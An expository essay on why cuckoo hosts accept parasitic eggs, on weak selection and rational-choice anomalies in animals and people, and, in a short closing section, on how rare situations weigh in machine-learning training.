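Across Britain, cuckoos parasitise about 6% of reed warbler nests. At that rate, warblers that accept every egg keep an average of 3.76 of their own eggs, compared with 3.53 for warblers that try to reject cuckoo eggs, so accepting is better even though it sometimes means raising a cuckoo. Reed warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs.

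The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that warblers make mistakes in 30% of nests without a cuckoo egg. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, treats this error rate as unknown and calculates how high it can be before rejecting eggs stops being beneficial. Her model assumes that a rejecting warbler finds and removes a cuckoo egg only 19% of the time. If one nest in 100 contains a cuckoo egg, mistakenly throwing out one warbler egg in about every 190 clutches without a cuckoo egg cancels the benefit of rejecting.

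### Why parents accept a strange chick

Even hosts that reject odd eggs feed a cuckoo chick, although its mouth is much redder than those of their own young. Lotem (1993), in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, argues that learning to tell chicks apart would do these parents more harm than good. Hosts learn what their own eggs look like, and they might similarly learn to recognise chicks from their first brood. But if that brood were a lone cuckoo, the parents would learn to accept cuckoos as their young and would reject their own chicks in later broods.

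A simplified version of the argument compares parents that learn with parents that accept every chick. Suppose each brood has a probability p of being a cuckoo. For any later brood, learning makes a difference in two cases:

- The first brood was a cuckoo and the later one is not, which has probability p × (1 − p). The parents reject their own chicks and lose a whole brood.
- The first brood was their own and the later one is a cuckoo, which has probability (1 − p) × p. The parents abandon the cuckoo and save the effort of raising it.

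The two probabilities are equal, so learning benefits the parents only if they gain more from abandoning a cuckoo than from raising a whole brood. They rarely could, because the cuckoo has already destroyed their own eggs or chicks. The conclusion is the same however common cuckoos are.

The argument doesn't apply to parasites that grow up alongside the host's chicks. Parents with such a parasite in their first brood would learn to accept both kinds of chick, so they would do no worse than parents that never learned. Selection can then favour learning in hosts, which would in turn favour parasites that look like the host's young. Parasitic *Vidua* finch chicks, for example, share the nest with the host's chicks and have closely matching patterns inside their mouths.

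Some parents do reject lone cuckoo chicks. In 2003 Naomi Langmore, Sarah Hunt and Rebecca Kilner reported that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned about 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and every nest with a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick, but never a brood of their own. Lotem's argument therefore rules out only one way of recognising chicks. Fairy-wrens would avoid the problem if they relied on a cue that a cuckoo in their first brood could not corrupt, such as finding only one chick in the nest.

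Learning by association can go wrong in the way Lotem describes. Mensah, Freitas and colleagues (2026) report in *Why we need ecology and evolution for a better understanding of misdirected behaviour* that azure-winged magpies learn to recognise their young gradually, and that disrupting this process leads parents to reject their own chicks or accept unrelated ones.

### Care for unrelated young without a parasite

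Mensah and colleagues argue that biologists too readily assume that caring for unrelated young is harmful. They recommend assuming at first that such behaviour has no effect on fitness, then measuring how often it occurs and how much it reduces fitness.

Some care for unrelated young benefits the carer. Male sticklebacks steal eggs from rivals' nests because females prefer to lay in nests that already contain eggs. Young prairie voles that help care for unrelated pups later raise faster-growing pups of their own.

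In other species, the mistake is probably too rare to matter. Male brilliant-thighed poison frogs carry tadpoles to water, including unrelated tadpoles that researchers put in their terrarium. In the wild, a male seldom finds another frog's tadpoles in his territory. Mensah and colleagues suggest that selection therefore favoured a rule based on location, so males don't need to recognise their young.

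### The rare-enemy effect

The frog's rule is safe because no other species depends on exploiting it. In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out that a rare exploiter can succeed even against a rule that works well, which they called the rare-enemy effect. A fish that snaps at anything resembling a worm usually gets a meal, so selection may keep the habit even if an anglerfish occasionally lures and eats such a fish.

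Selection also acts unevenly on cuckoos and their hosts. Every cuckoo alive descends entirely from cuckoos that fooled a host, while many of a reed warbler's ancestors never met a cuckoo. If 6% of nests contain a cuckoo egg, a host needs to detect one in only about 1 nest out of 17, whereas every cuckoo chick needs to fool its host. If a cuckoo that fails dies and a host that fails loses its brood, selection on the cuckoo's deception is about 17 times as strong as selection on the host's defence. However, there are fewer cuckoos than hosts, so useful mutations arise less often in cuckoos.

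Selection on the host can still be far stronger than drift. Suppose a host always recognises a cuckoo egg, saves 2.5 of its own eggs by removing it, and never makes a mistake when its nest has no cuckoo egg. In a species with an effective population size (Ne) of 10,000, this ability would be effectively neutral only if cuckoos parasitised well below one nest in 25,000.

The harm from mistakes matters long before cuckoos become that rare. If cuckoos parasitized one nest in 25,000, losing one good egg in every 10,000 clutches would cancel the benefit of rejecting cuckoo eggs. Drift is therefore an unlikely explanation when a host accepts a cuckoo egg in the wild. Either a better rule has not yet had time to spread, or the alternatives are worse.

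### How quickly a defence could spread

A host that never made mistakes would have an advantage over one that accepted every egg of

s = 2.5p / (4 × (1 − p)).

The table shows how long the ability would take to spread in the simplest model, where each bird has one copy of the gene.

| Nests with a cuckoo egg | Advantage | Generations to rise from 1% to 99% of birds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 1,460 |
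| 6% | 4.0% | 235 |
| 20% | 15.6% | 63 |

If a generation lasts two years, even the fastest of these takes more than a century. The ability must also arise by mutation and avoid being lost by chance early on, and any mistakes it causes slow its spread.

Several hosts appear to have changed much faster than this. Davies reports that magpies in one part of Spain became 28% more likely to reject odd eggs over nine years, while the share of nests parasitised by great spotted cuckoos rose from 40% to 60%. Azure-winged magpies in Japan also rejected more eggs within about a decade, after common cuckoos began to parasitise them. Davies cautions that individual birds may have adjusted their behaviour, so these increases aren't clear evidence of genetic change.

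Comparisons between species are better evidence that hosts evolve defences. Some birds are unsuitable hosts because they nest in holes cuckoos can't enter or feed their chicks seeds, which young cuckoos can't live on. These birds rarely reject odd eggs. Suitable hosts reject them much more often, which suggests that parasitism favoured the behaviour.

### Reed warblers as cuckoos disappeared

If individual hosts can adjust their defences, they should also lower them quickly when parasites decline. Thorogood and Davies (2013) tested this at Wicken Fen in eastern England in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*. Cuckoos parasitised 24% of reed warbler nests there in 1985 and 1% in 2012, while the number of warblers stayed about the same.

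The researchers put one model egg in each nest, either clearly different from a reed warbler's eggs or similar to them. At some nests, they displayed a stuffed or wooden cuckoo before adding a similar egg.

| Years | Different eggs rejected | Similar eggs rejected | Similar eggs rejected after a cuckoo appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 31 of 42 | 1 of 25 | 9 of 23 |
| 1997 | 32 of 126 | 6 of 39 | 5 of 30 |
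| 2012 | 11 of 59 | 3 of 26 | 1 of 14 |

Rejection of the different eggs fell from 74% to 25% by 1997. The further fall to 19% by 2012 could easily be due to chance. The share of pairs that mobbed a cuckoo at the nest, calling and snapping their bills at it, fell from 90% to 38%. The warblers continued to mob jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they had not become less aggressive in general.

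Genetic change is much too slow to explain the fall in rejection. The ratio of rejections to acceptances fell about eightfold between 1985–86 and 1997, or roughly six generations. If genes alone determined whether a bird rejected eggs, rejecters would have had to leave about 30% fewer offspring than other birds in every generation. But the 1996 estimates imply that even in nests without a cuckoo egg, a bird that tries to reject loses only 9% of its eggs.

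*Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, by Davies and Welbergen, also provides direct evidence that individuals adjust their defences. In their experiments, reed warblers mobbed cuckoos more after seeing their neighbours do so. Watching neighbours mob a parrot, a harmless control, had no such effect. Being able to stop mobbing is useful because mobbing is risky. Cuckoos resemble hawks, and *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention* reports that the alarm calls of a related species, the great reed warbler, attract cuckoos.

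Lindholm found that many warblers in places without cuckoos can recognise a foreign egg but don't reject it. At two sites where cuckoos did not parasitise reed warblers during her study, some birds pecked hard at a solid model egg, up to 100 times in half an hour, and then incubated it anyway. At one of these sites, warblers rejected real eggs painted brown, which are easier to break, more often than the solid models. They rejected the painted eggs about as often as warblers at Wicken Fen did. A low rejection rate can therefore result from a decision not to act rather than an inability to recognise a foreign egg.

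It is less clear what the warblers respond to. Lindholm displayed stuffed cuckoos at nests at both sites without parasitism, and at one of them she also played cuckoo calls for several hours a day. Neither increased rejection. She also moved 35 warblers from Wicken Fen to a site without cuckoos to see whether they would behave like their new neighbours. She later found the nests of only two pairs that included a moved bird. Both pairs accepted the model egg, but two nests are too few to settle the question.

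Selection produced the ability to adjust, and cuckoo numbers vary enough to favour it. In Lindholm's simulations, half of the new cuckoo populations founded by one female died out within five years. Reed warblers also tend to breed about 50 kilometres from where they hatched, so their parents' risk is a poor guide to their own.

### Village weavers on islands without cuckoos

The diederik cuckoo lays eggs in the nests of the village weaver, an African bird, and its eggs mimic the weaver's own. Each female weaver lays eggs of a consistent colour and pattern that differ from those of other females, which makes a foreign egg easier to spot. People took weavers from southern Africa to Mauritius in 1886 and from West Africa to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola more than 200 years ago. Neither island has a parasite that mimics weaver eggs.

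Lahti (2006), in *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism*, estimates that the host birds have lived without cuckoo parasitism for about 60 generations on Mauritius and more than 100 on Hispaniola. On both islands, each female's eggs have come to vary more, and different females' eggs have become more alike.

Lahti replaced one egg in each nest with an egg from another weaver. Weavers rejected 65% of the eggs that looked different from their own in South Africa and 55% on Mauritius, a difference that could be due to chance. They rejected 55% in The Gambia but only 15% on Hispaniola.

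Eggs on Hispaniola are so similar that the test was harder there, so this result could overstate how much of their ability to recognise foreign eggs the island's weavers had lost. Lahti therefore painted some eggs in colours that are common in Africa but rare or absent on Hispaniola, and took South African eggs to Mauritius. Island weavers were as likely as African weavers to reject a foreign egg that differed from their own by the same amount. They had kept the ability to recognise foreign eggs, although the egg patterns that made it effective had decayed.

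The result also resolved an earlier disagreement. Cruz and Wiley (1989), in *The decline of an adaptation*, found that weavers on Hispaniola rejected few foreign eggs. Ten years later, Robert and Sorci found that the weavers rejected 68% of eggs that looked different from their own, and suggested that rejection had increased rapidly after another parasite, the shiny cowbird, reached the island in the 1970s. Lahti chose test eggs using roughly the method of each study, and weavers rejected 15% of those chosen by the first method and 64% of those chosen by the second, so the apparent increase came from the choice of eggs.

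A similar pattern appears in the leiothrix, an Asian songbird that people introduced to Hawaii between 1911 and 1937. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* reports that the variation in its egg color has changed but its tendency to reject foreign eggs has not.

In the earlier example, mutation takes roughly 100,000 generations to destroy an unused ability that doesn't reduce fitness, so it isn't surprising that egg recognition has lasted 100 generations. New mutations alone can't explain how quickly the egg patterns changed, so existing genetic differences, drift or selection for other colours must have contributed.

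Lahti suggests that recognition may be little burden to a bird with nothing to reject, whereas a weaver has to colour its eggs every time it lays. The brain may also use the same circuits for other tasks, which would protect the ability.

In *Relaxed selection in the wild*, Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) apply this reasoning to other traits that have lost their original function. They distinguish disadvantages a trait always has, such as the energy needed to build it, from those that arise only in particular environments.

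Different parts of one defence can disappear at different speeds, as they have in ground squirrels. A Californian population that has lived without rattlesnakes for about 70,000 years has lost nearly all its resistance to their venom, but still recognises the snakes and throws sand at them. Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for about three million years, neither recognise snakes nor resist their venom.

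If a squirrel generation lasts about two years, these periods are roughly 35,000 and 1.5 million generations, on either side of the 100,000 in that example. Two populations are too few to confirm the estimate, but they are consistent with the idea that an ability can persist long after it stops being useful if keeping it barely reduces fitness.

### Late adaptation or the best available rule

Biologists disagree about whether hosts that accept parasitic eggs have yet to evolve a better response. The evolutionary-lag explanation is that rejecting the eggs would leave hosts with more offspring, but the variant needed to do so has not arisen or has not had time to spread. The equilibrium explanation is that accepting already does at least as well as rejecting. *Conditional host responses to Cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism* describes this disagreement over hosts that reject only some eggs.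 These hosts may be balancing the risk of parasitism against the risk of mistakes.

North America provides good evidence of lag. Over the past 200 years, as people cleared forests, brown-headed cowbirds spread into areas where many birds had never met them. Davies reports that Hosoi and Rothstein found stronger defences in grassland and scrub birds, which have lived with cowbirds for longer, than in forest birds. Among the long-standing hosts, larger species lose fewer chicks to a cowbird and have weaker defences, but among the new hosts the strength of the defence is unrelated to the losses. Defences therefore seem to match losses only where selection has had enough time.

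The dunnock, a small European songbird, is another likely case of lag. Its own eggs are plain blue, yet it accepts spotted brown cuckoo eggs, so it can hardly be mistaking them for its own. In Britain it is parasitised about as often as species that reject odd eggs. Chaucer described the cuckoo as the dunnock's murderer in about 1382, so the dunnock has had at least about 300 generations to evolve a defence. That is long enough for a flawless defence to spread at a 6% parasitism rate, but not if parasitism was much rarer or the right mutation took a long time to appear.

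Accepting a parasitic egg can be evolutionarily stable even when the egg looks different from the host's own, because rejecting it can harm the host in several ways. Small-billed hosts, for example, may be unable to remove a cowbird's thick-shelled egg, so they can only accept it or abandon the nest. Abandoning the nest may be worse if they could still raise some of their own chicks alongside the cowbird.

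Learning has drawbacks at the egg stage too. *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age* (Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi, 1992) reports that mainly younger great reed warblers accepted cuckoo eggs. Inexperienced birds may not know how much their own eggs vary, so if they rejected the odd one out, they would risk rejecting one of their own. Some acceptance can persist indefinitely because every generation has to learn.

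Parasites may also punish rejection. In Spain, an experiment with magpies supported the idea that great spotted cuckoos destroy the broods of hosts that remove their eggs. Accepting a cuckoo egg can then be worthwhile, because magpies often raise some of their own chicks alongside the cuckoo. This doesn't explain why hosts of the common cuckoo accept its eggs, because those hosts have no chicks of their own left to protect.

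The equilibrium explanation is stronger for reed warblers and well-matched eggs, since parasitism is usually below the estimated threshold. It is weaker for a Hungarian population of great reed warblers, where cuckoos parasitise 50–70% of nests. At such rates, accepting cuckoo eggs is the better policy only if rejection would greatly reduce the host's breeding success or the host is very poor at recognising them.

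Davies concludes that each explanation is probably right for some hosts. Of 51 cowbird hosts, 27 rejected fewer than a quarter of odd eggs, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts. Lag could explain the difference, because many cowbird species have only recently become hosts. But cowbirds also use many different hosts, which could create a stable mixture of species that reject odd eggs and species that accept them.

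### How an exploiter changes the strength of selection

Unlike an ordinary rare situation, brood parasitism becomes more common when animals handle it badly, because every mistake by a host adds to the next generation of parasites.

Lindholm's estimates for cuckoos suggest how quickly this could happen. At her highest estimate, a female lays 9.2 eggs a year, half of them female. If 11% of those daughters survive to breed at the same site, each female adds 0.51 breeding daughters a year, while 36% of adult females die, so the population grows by about 15% a year. If parasitism grew at the same rate, it would rise from 1% to 17% of nests in about 21 years, far sooner than a genetic defence could spread. Her lower estimates of egg production imply a shrinking population, so rapid growth is possible but far from certain.

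Parasites also evolve to exploit what hosts fail to notice, and selection improves their deception only where hosts check for it. Reed warblers are more likely to reject an egg if it is poorly matched or appears in the early morning, when the warblers lay their own. Cuckoos that parasitise them lay well-matched eggs in the afternoon. Dunnocks accept any egg, and the cuckoos that parasitise them lay eggs that look nothing like dunnock eggs.

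Davies suggests that a perfect copy of the host's egg may not always be the most effective egg for a parasite to lay. Herring gulls prefer model eggs that are slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own, and cuckoo eggs tend to differ from their hosts' eggs in the same two ways.

A successful parasite strengthens selection against the host mistake it depends on. The advantage of a flawless defence rises from 0.6% when cuckoos use 1% of nests to 15.6% when they use 20%. But the defence also reduces the number of parasites. With Lindholm's highest estimate of cuckoo egg production, the cuckoo population would stop growing if hosts rejected 29% of the cuckoo eggs they now accept.

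Fugo Takasu and colleagues combined these effects in a 1993 model. In the model, cuckoos multiply while hosts accept their eggs, then a gene for rejecting the eggs spreads and reduces the number of cuckoos. Once parasitism falls below the level at which rejection benefits hosts, the gene stops spreading. The host population can settle into a mix of accepters and rejecters, even when rejection has had plenty of time to spread to every host.

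Takasu later extended the model to parasites that use many host species, such as cowbirds. The hosts that suffer most evolve defences, which reduces the number of cowbirds. Parasitism of the remaining hosts can then fall below the level at which each would evolve defences, so they may accept cowbird eggs indefinitely.

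## Whether inconsistent choices in people and animals fall where selection was weak

Biologists can count cuckoo eggs, so they can estimate how often a host must decide whether to reject one and how much fitness it loses through a mistake. Nobody has comparable figures for most choices between foods, mates or gambles, where researchers usually look for inconsistency. If weak selection is the cause, inconsistency should be most common in decisions for which an animal's ancestors had the smallest φ × c (the encounter rate multiplied by the fitness lost through a wrong choice). It should also vary between individuals and run in families, unless drift has spread one faulty variant to the whole species.

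### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured consistency in 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, with a different exchange rate between the accounts each time. Only one account, picked at random with equal chances, would pay out.

Suppose a person can have up to 100 points in account X or 50 in account Y, or a mixture, and picks 20 in X and 40 in Y. Later the limits are 50 in X and 100 in Y, and the same person picks 40 in X and 20 in Y. Both times, the person could have chosen the other mixture with a fifth of the budget left over. No single ranking of the mixtures in which more points are better can produce both choices. Choi and colleagues scored consistency by how far they had to shrink a person's budgets before such contradictions disappeared. This person would score 0.8, where 1 is perfectly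 consistent.

The average score was 0.88. Older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those with high incomes. A high score requires only a consistent ranking, so people can violate expected utility, or even make obvious mistakes, and still score high. Someone who put everything in account X every time would score 1, although X was often the worse deal. When the researchers also penalised choices that favoured the more expensive account, the average fell to 0.73.

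In the Netherlands, people who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15–19% more household wealth than others with similar incomes and education. Inconsistency may therefore cost people money today, though a correlation can't establish that, and wealth is not the same as evolutionary fitness.

It is also unclear which ancestral decision the task resembles. φ is zero if the comparison is with dividing points between accounts, which human ancestors never did, but close to one if it is with dividing time and effort between uncertain sources of food, which they did constantly. The scores confirm that people differ in consistency, but not that inconsistency is concentrated where selection was weak.

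### What twins reveal

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings, the genetic share of the variation in a trait is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If the correlations were 0.30 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins, genes would account for 30% of the variation.

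Cesarini, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *The Behavioral Genetics of Behavioral Anomalies*, surveyed more than 11,000 Swedish twins. They found moderate heritability for several biases, including loss aversion, sticking with the default option, and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone). Growing up in the same family made little difference. Pinker (2014), in *Problem Solving*, a newspaper column, puts the genetic share at 20–30%.

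Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, studied a direct violation of expected utility, the Allais problem, in 1,199 Japanese twins. It consists of two choices:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: $1 million for certain | B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
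| 2 | C: 11% chance of $1 million | D: 10% chance of $5 million |

Options C and D are A and B with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each. Under expected utility theory, removing the same thing from both options can't change which is better, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. But many people choose A and D. In earlier American and Dutch samples, about half of participants gave an inconsistent pair of answers.

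Genes accounted for about a third of the variation in the twins' answers. When 174 participants answered again four months later, only 68% gave the same response. Shikishima and colleagues treat the changed answers as measurement error, and on that assumption genes explain about half of the lasting differences. People who chose B and D, a consistent pair with higher average winnings, tended to be more intelligent, largely because the same genes influenced both intelligence and choices.

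These findings fit the prediction about relatives, but they are weak evidence for it because most psychological traits are heritable. Shikishima and colleagues cite estimates that genes account for more than half of the variation in intelligence and nearly half of the variation in personality. Heritable variation also doesn't show that selection was weak, because mutations in many genes could maintain that variation despite strong selection, as with mental disorders.

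### Animals choosing food and mates

In 2013 Monteiro and colleagues trained starlings with five options that differed in how long food took to arrive, or six that differed in how likely it was to arrive. The birds then chose from sets of two or three. Their preferences were transitive, and adding a third option didn't change how they ranked the other two. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* also reports no violations of transitivity when mice chose between rewards of different sizes or probabilities.

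Mate choice, which directly affects reproduction, is also mostly consistent. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male flies ranked females transitively and had more offspring as a result. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish ranked three males consistently. Random choices would have produced about 30 consistent rankings, because six of the eight possible combinations of choices between pairs are consistent.

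Animals therefore seem to choose consistently where selection was probably strong. But we can't tell whether they are less consistent elsewhere without equally careful tests of decisions that mattered little to their ancestors. Consistent choices can also be poor ones, as when starlings reliably gave up food for useless information.

Some apparent inconsistencies disappear in better experiments. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* describes starlings that chose between a larger, later meal and a smaller, sooner one. Their preference seemed to depend on which inferior third option was available. But the third options provided different amounts of food over a session. When the researchers gave extra food to equalise intake, the effect disappeared. Changing intake without any third option also shifted the birds' preference, so hunger was the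 more likely cause.

D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, come closer to comparing high and low stakes. Twelve monkeys chose between a favourite food alone and the same food with an extra item. The table shows how many monkeys did not reliably prefer the larger option.

| Time between choices | Extra item the monkey liked fairly well | Extra item the monkey liked much less |
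|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 30 seconds | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The monkeys left the extra food mostly when it was worth little to them. The five that left it with the longer interval were among the eight that left it with the shorter one, which hints at lasting individual differences. But eating a disliked item may delay the next chance at a favourite, so ignoring it may not be a mistake. Even well-adapted animals also make more errors when choosing between nearly equal options.

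### Paying people a month's income

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested in *Cognitive Biases* whether people stop making mistakes when a great deal of money is at stake. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 and others $130, slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

One problem concerned a disease that affects 1% of women. A test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result is ill is

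0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%,

but most students gave a much higher figure. In another problem, students had to decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. One version used colours and numbers, and the other concerned the legal drinking age in a bar. The researchers also asked trick questions with tempting wrong answers.

| Task | Correct with the $1.30 bonus | Correct with the $130 bonus |
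|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | 48% |
| Disease and accident risks, as percentages | 11% | 8% |
| The same risks, as numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
| Card task, colours and numbers | 19% | 14% |
| Card task, drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. In another task, an arbitrary number influenced students' estimates just as strongly at both levels of pay. Students spent about 40% longer on each question because of the larger bonus, so they were evidently trying harder. Enke and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is mainly conceptual, and that extra effort rarely leads people to the right way to look at a problem.

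These results count against the idea that people could easily avoid such errors but don't bother when little is at stake. They are much weaker evidence about evolution, because a bonus only changes how much effort people make with the brains they already have. A bonus would fail if selection had never favoured the ability to combine percentages, but it would also fail if people were applying a rule that served their ancestors well. And if the bonus had worked, weak selection might still have explained why people made so little effort without it.

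Setting the card task in a bar raised performance by about 40 percentage points, far more than a hundredfold increase in pay did. Enke and colleagues note that this version may prompt people to look for cheats. Detecting cheats was plausibly important to human ancestors. But students also know drinking laws from experience, so the difference isn't clear evidence of past selection.

### When circular preferences bring in the most food

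According to other explanations, the inconsistent choice was not a mistake in the environment where it evolved. In the model by McNamara and colleagues, circular preferences can maximise food intake because the foods available now indicate which will be available soon. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains that the foods must also take different amounts of time to handle.

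Suppose low tide exposes a shore for ten minutes at a time, and a bird eats as much as it can before the water returns. A crab provides 10 units of energy and takes all ten minutes to eat. A shrimp provides 6 units and takes four minutes. A bed of worms provides 1.1 units per minute for as long as the bird stays. A crab or shrimp escapes unless the bird takes it immediately, and no other food appears before the tide comes in.

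| Foods present | Intake if the bird starts with the first | Intake if it starts with the second | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crab and shrimp | 10 | 6 | Crab |
| Shrimp and worms | 6 + 6.6 = 12.6 | 11 | Shrimp |
| Worms and crab | 11 | 10 | Worms |

The bird prefers crab to shrimp, shrimp to worms, and worms to crab, yet it gets the most food possible every time. If all three are present, it should eat the shrimp first and then the worms. Adding worms therefore changes its first choice from crab to shrimp. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice between the others.

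The bird ranks total amounts of food consistently. The circle appears only if an observer records the first food the bird takes and ignores what it can eat afterwards. If a laboratory offered the same foods but removed the worms after each choice, the bird would lose food by following the same rule.

Danger can have a similar effect. Fawcett and colleagues explain that a well-fed animal should avoid a rich but dangerous feeding place. Even so, having that place nearby lets the animal safely settle for poorer food now, because it can go there when its reserves run low.

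### When good and bad conditions last

Lasting conditions can also favour behaviour that looks too optimistic. Suppose an animal must survive 100 days before it can breed, and predators are common half the time. A cautious animal has a 95% chance of surviving a day when predators are common and 99% when they are rare. A bold animal finds more food, and its chances are 94% and 99.2%. The cautious animal is safer on an average day, with a 97% chance of survival against 96.6%.

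| How predator numbers change | Cautious animals that survive 100 days | Bold animals that survive 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| At random every day | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Not at all during the 100 days | 19% | 22% |

If predators stay common, almost every animal dies whatever it does. Behaviour therefore affects survival mainly when predators are rare, so selection favours animals that act as if predators are rare. Fawcett and colleagues call this optimism about risk.

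They explain the "hot hand" belief in a similar way. Many people think a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score again, although the data they cite show no such link. In nature, food often comes in clusters, so one success is a good reason to expect another.

Past conditions can also affect how animals respond to present ones. A honeybee that expects a 50% sugar solution is more likely to abandon a 20% solution than a bee that has only ever had 20%. Researchers have found such contrast effects in bees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads or pigeons. This pattern could reflect differences in ancestry as well as in how much each species' environment fluctuates.

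### Cheap errors that prevent costly ones

Selection can also favour frequent small errors if they prevent rare large ones, an idea called error management. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, apply it to generosity towards strangers. Let q be the chance of meeting a stranger again, k the cost of helping someone you never see again, and b the value of the relationship you lose by refusing someone you would have met again. Helping is better on average when q × b is greater than (1 − q) × k, or

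q > k / (b + k).

If the relationship is worth 20 times what the helper gives up, the chance of meeting again needs to be only about 5%, so somebody who is 90% sure of never seeing a stranger again should still help. In simulations that Krasnow and Delton describe, selection favoured helping under most of the conditions tested, even when the agents would never meet their partners again.

This doesn't require mistaken beliefs, because the helper may judge the odds correctly and help anyway. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, distinguish biased thinking, which can be optimal, from biased outcomes, which are not.

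Error management theory explains why errors lean in one direction, but not why a person or animal would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Weighing each error by its probability and the harm it does maximises expected utility, and therefore produces consistent choices. Error management and weak selection both leave less harmful errors in place, but under error management those errors result from strong selection against the more harmful ones.

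### Simulated gamblers

A taste for risk can likewise reduce average gains without making choices inconsistent. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, simulated populations that chose between pairs of gambles. The populations began with 15 strategies, which combined three attitudes to risk with five ways of judging probabilities. The simulations ran for 100 generations in each of 10,000 environments, and strategies that earned more left more offspring.

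All the agents chose with some random error. An agent picked the option it valued more with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is how much more it valued that option and β is lower when choices are more random. With a β of 0.4 and a Δ of 5, it picked the preferred option 88% of the time. When choices were fairly reliable, agents that simply maximised average reward did best. When choices were very random, risk-seeking agents that judged probabilities accurately did best. Risk-seekers give large rewards extra weight, which tends to widen the gap between options and so makes random errors less likely.

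Wu and Pulcu then let 1,000 randomly generated strategies compete in each environment. The winners tended to be risk-seeking, and their choices could be reliable or random. But the simulation left out scarcity, so it may underestimate the danger of gambling when a bad outcome means starvation.

In the version with 15 strategies, the risk-neutral and risk-seeking strategies that judged probabilities accurately often survived together while the others died out. Wu and Pulcu suggest this happened because the two usually led to similar choices, so neither had a clear advantage. Differences in risk-taking could therefore persist partly because selection between these two strategies is weak, even if selection against worse ones is strong.

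### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in which mistakes they fit best and in what should change them.

| Explanation | What it explains best | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak selection | Small errors that vary between individuals and families | Errors increase as ancestral φ × c falls, and isolated populations err in different ways |
| Lasting conditions | Circular preferences or contrast effects shared by most of a species | The behaviour becomes the best choice when researchers restore natural patterns of change |
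| Error management | Errors that lean towards caution or generosity | The lean reverses over generations when the other error becomes more costly |
| Changes in hunger | Preferences that shift with an inferior third option | The shift disappears when all animals have eaten the same amount |

The worms' circular preference among three odours could fit weak selection, since it required particular doses that wild worms may rarely meet. But nobody has measured how often wild worms meet those doses or how much the choice matters. The inherited differences in answers to the Allais problem also fit weak selection, but they would fit stronger selection opposed by many mutations equally well.

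Fawcett and colleagues suggest testing their theory by letting fruit flies or nematodes evolve under controlled patterns of environmental change. One group of populations could live where available foods usually stay available, and another where the available foods change at random. A third could have only one food, so that selection no longer acted on choices between foods.

If lasting conditions favour circular preferences, populations in the first group should evolve similar ones, and those in the second should not. If weak selection is responsible, choices in the third group should deteriorate in ways that differ between populations. New mutations could take thousands of generations to have a visible effect, so the populations would need to start with a lot of genetic variation.

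## How machine-learning training treats rare situations

Unlike biologists, the developers of a machine-learning system can often count how many times a situation came up in its training, because they choose the examples it learns from. Most of these systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. The training distribution is the range of situations the examples come from, together with how often each one occurs.

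After each response, a formula called the loss function gives a number that is higher for worse responses. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new examples. If situation 1 has probability p₁ and loss L₁, situation 2 has probability p₂ and loss L₂, and so on, the average step is

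−η × (p₁ × gradient of L₁ + p₂ × gradient of L₂ + ...),

where η sets the size of the steps.

The influence of a mistake on training is therefore its frequency multiplied by the gradient of its penalty, much as selection against a mistake is about φ × c. A mistake that occurs in one example in 1,000 and carries a hundredth of the usual penalty has about 1/100,000 of the influence of a similar mistake that occurs in every example at full penalty. A situation that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. Even a common and severe mistake adds nothing if no small change to the parameters would reduce it, just as selection can't remove a mistake that no heritable variant avoids.

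The chance that a situation of probability p never appears among n random examples is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

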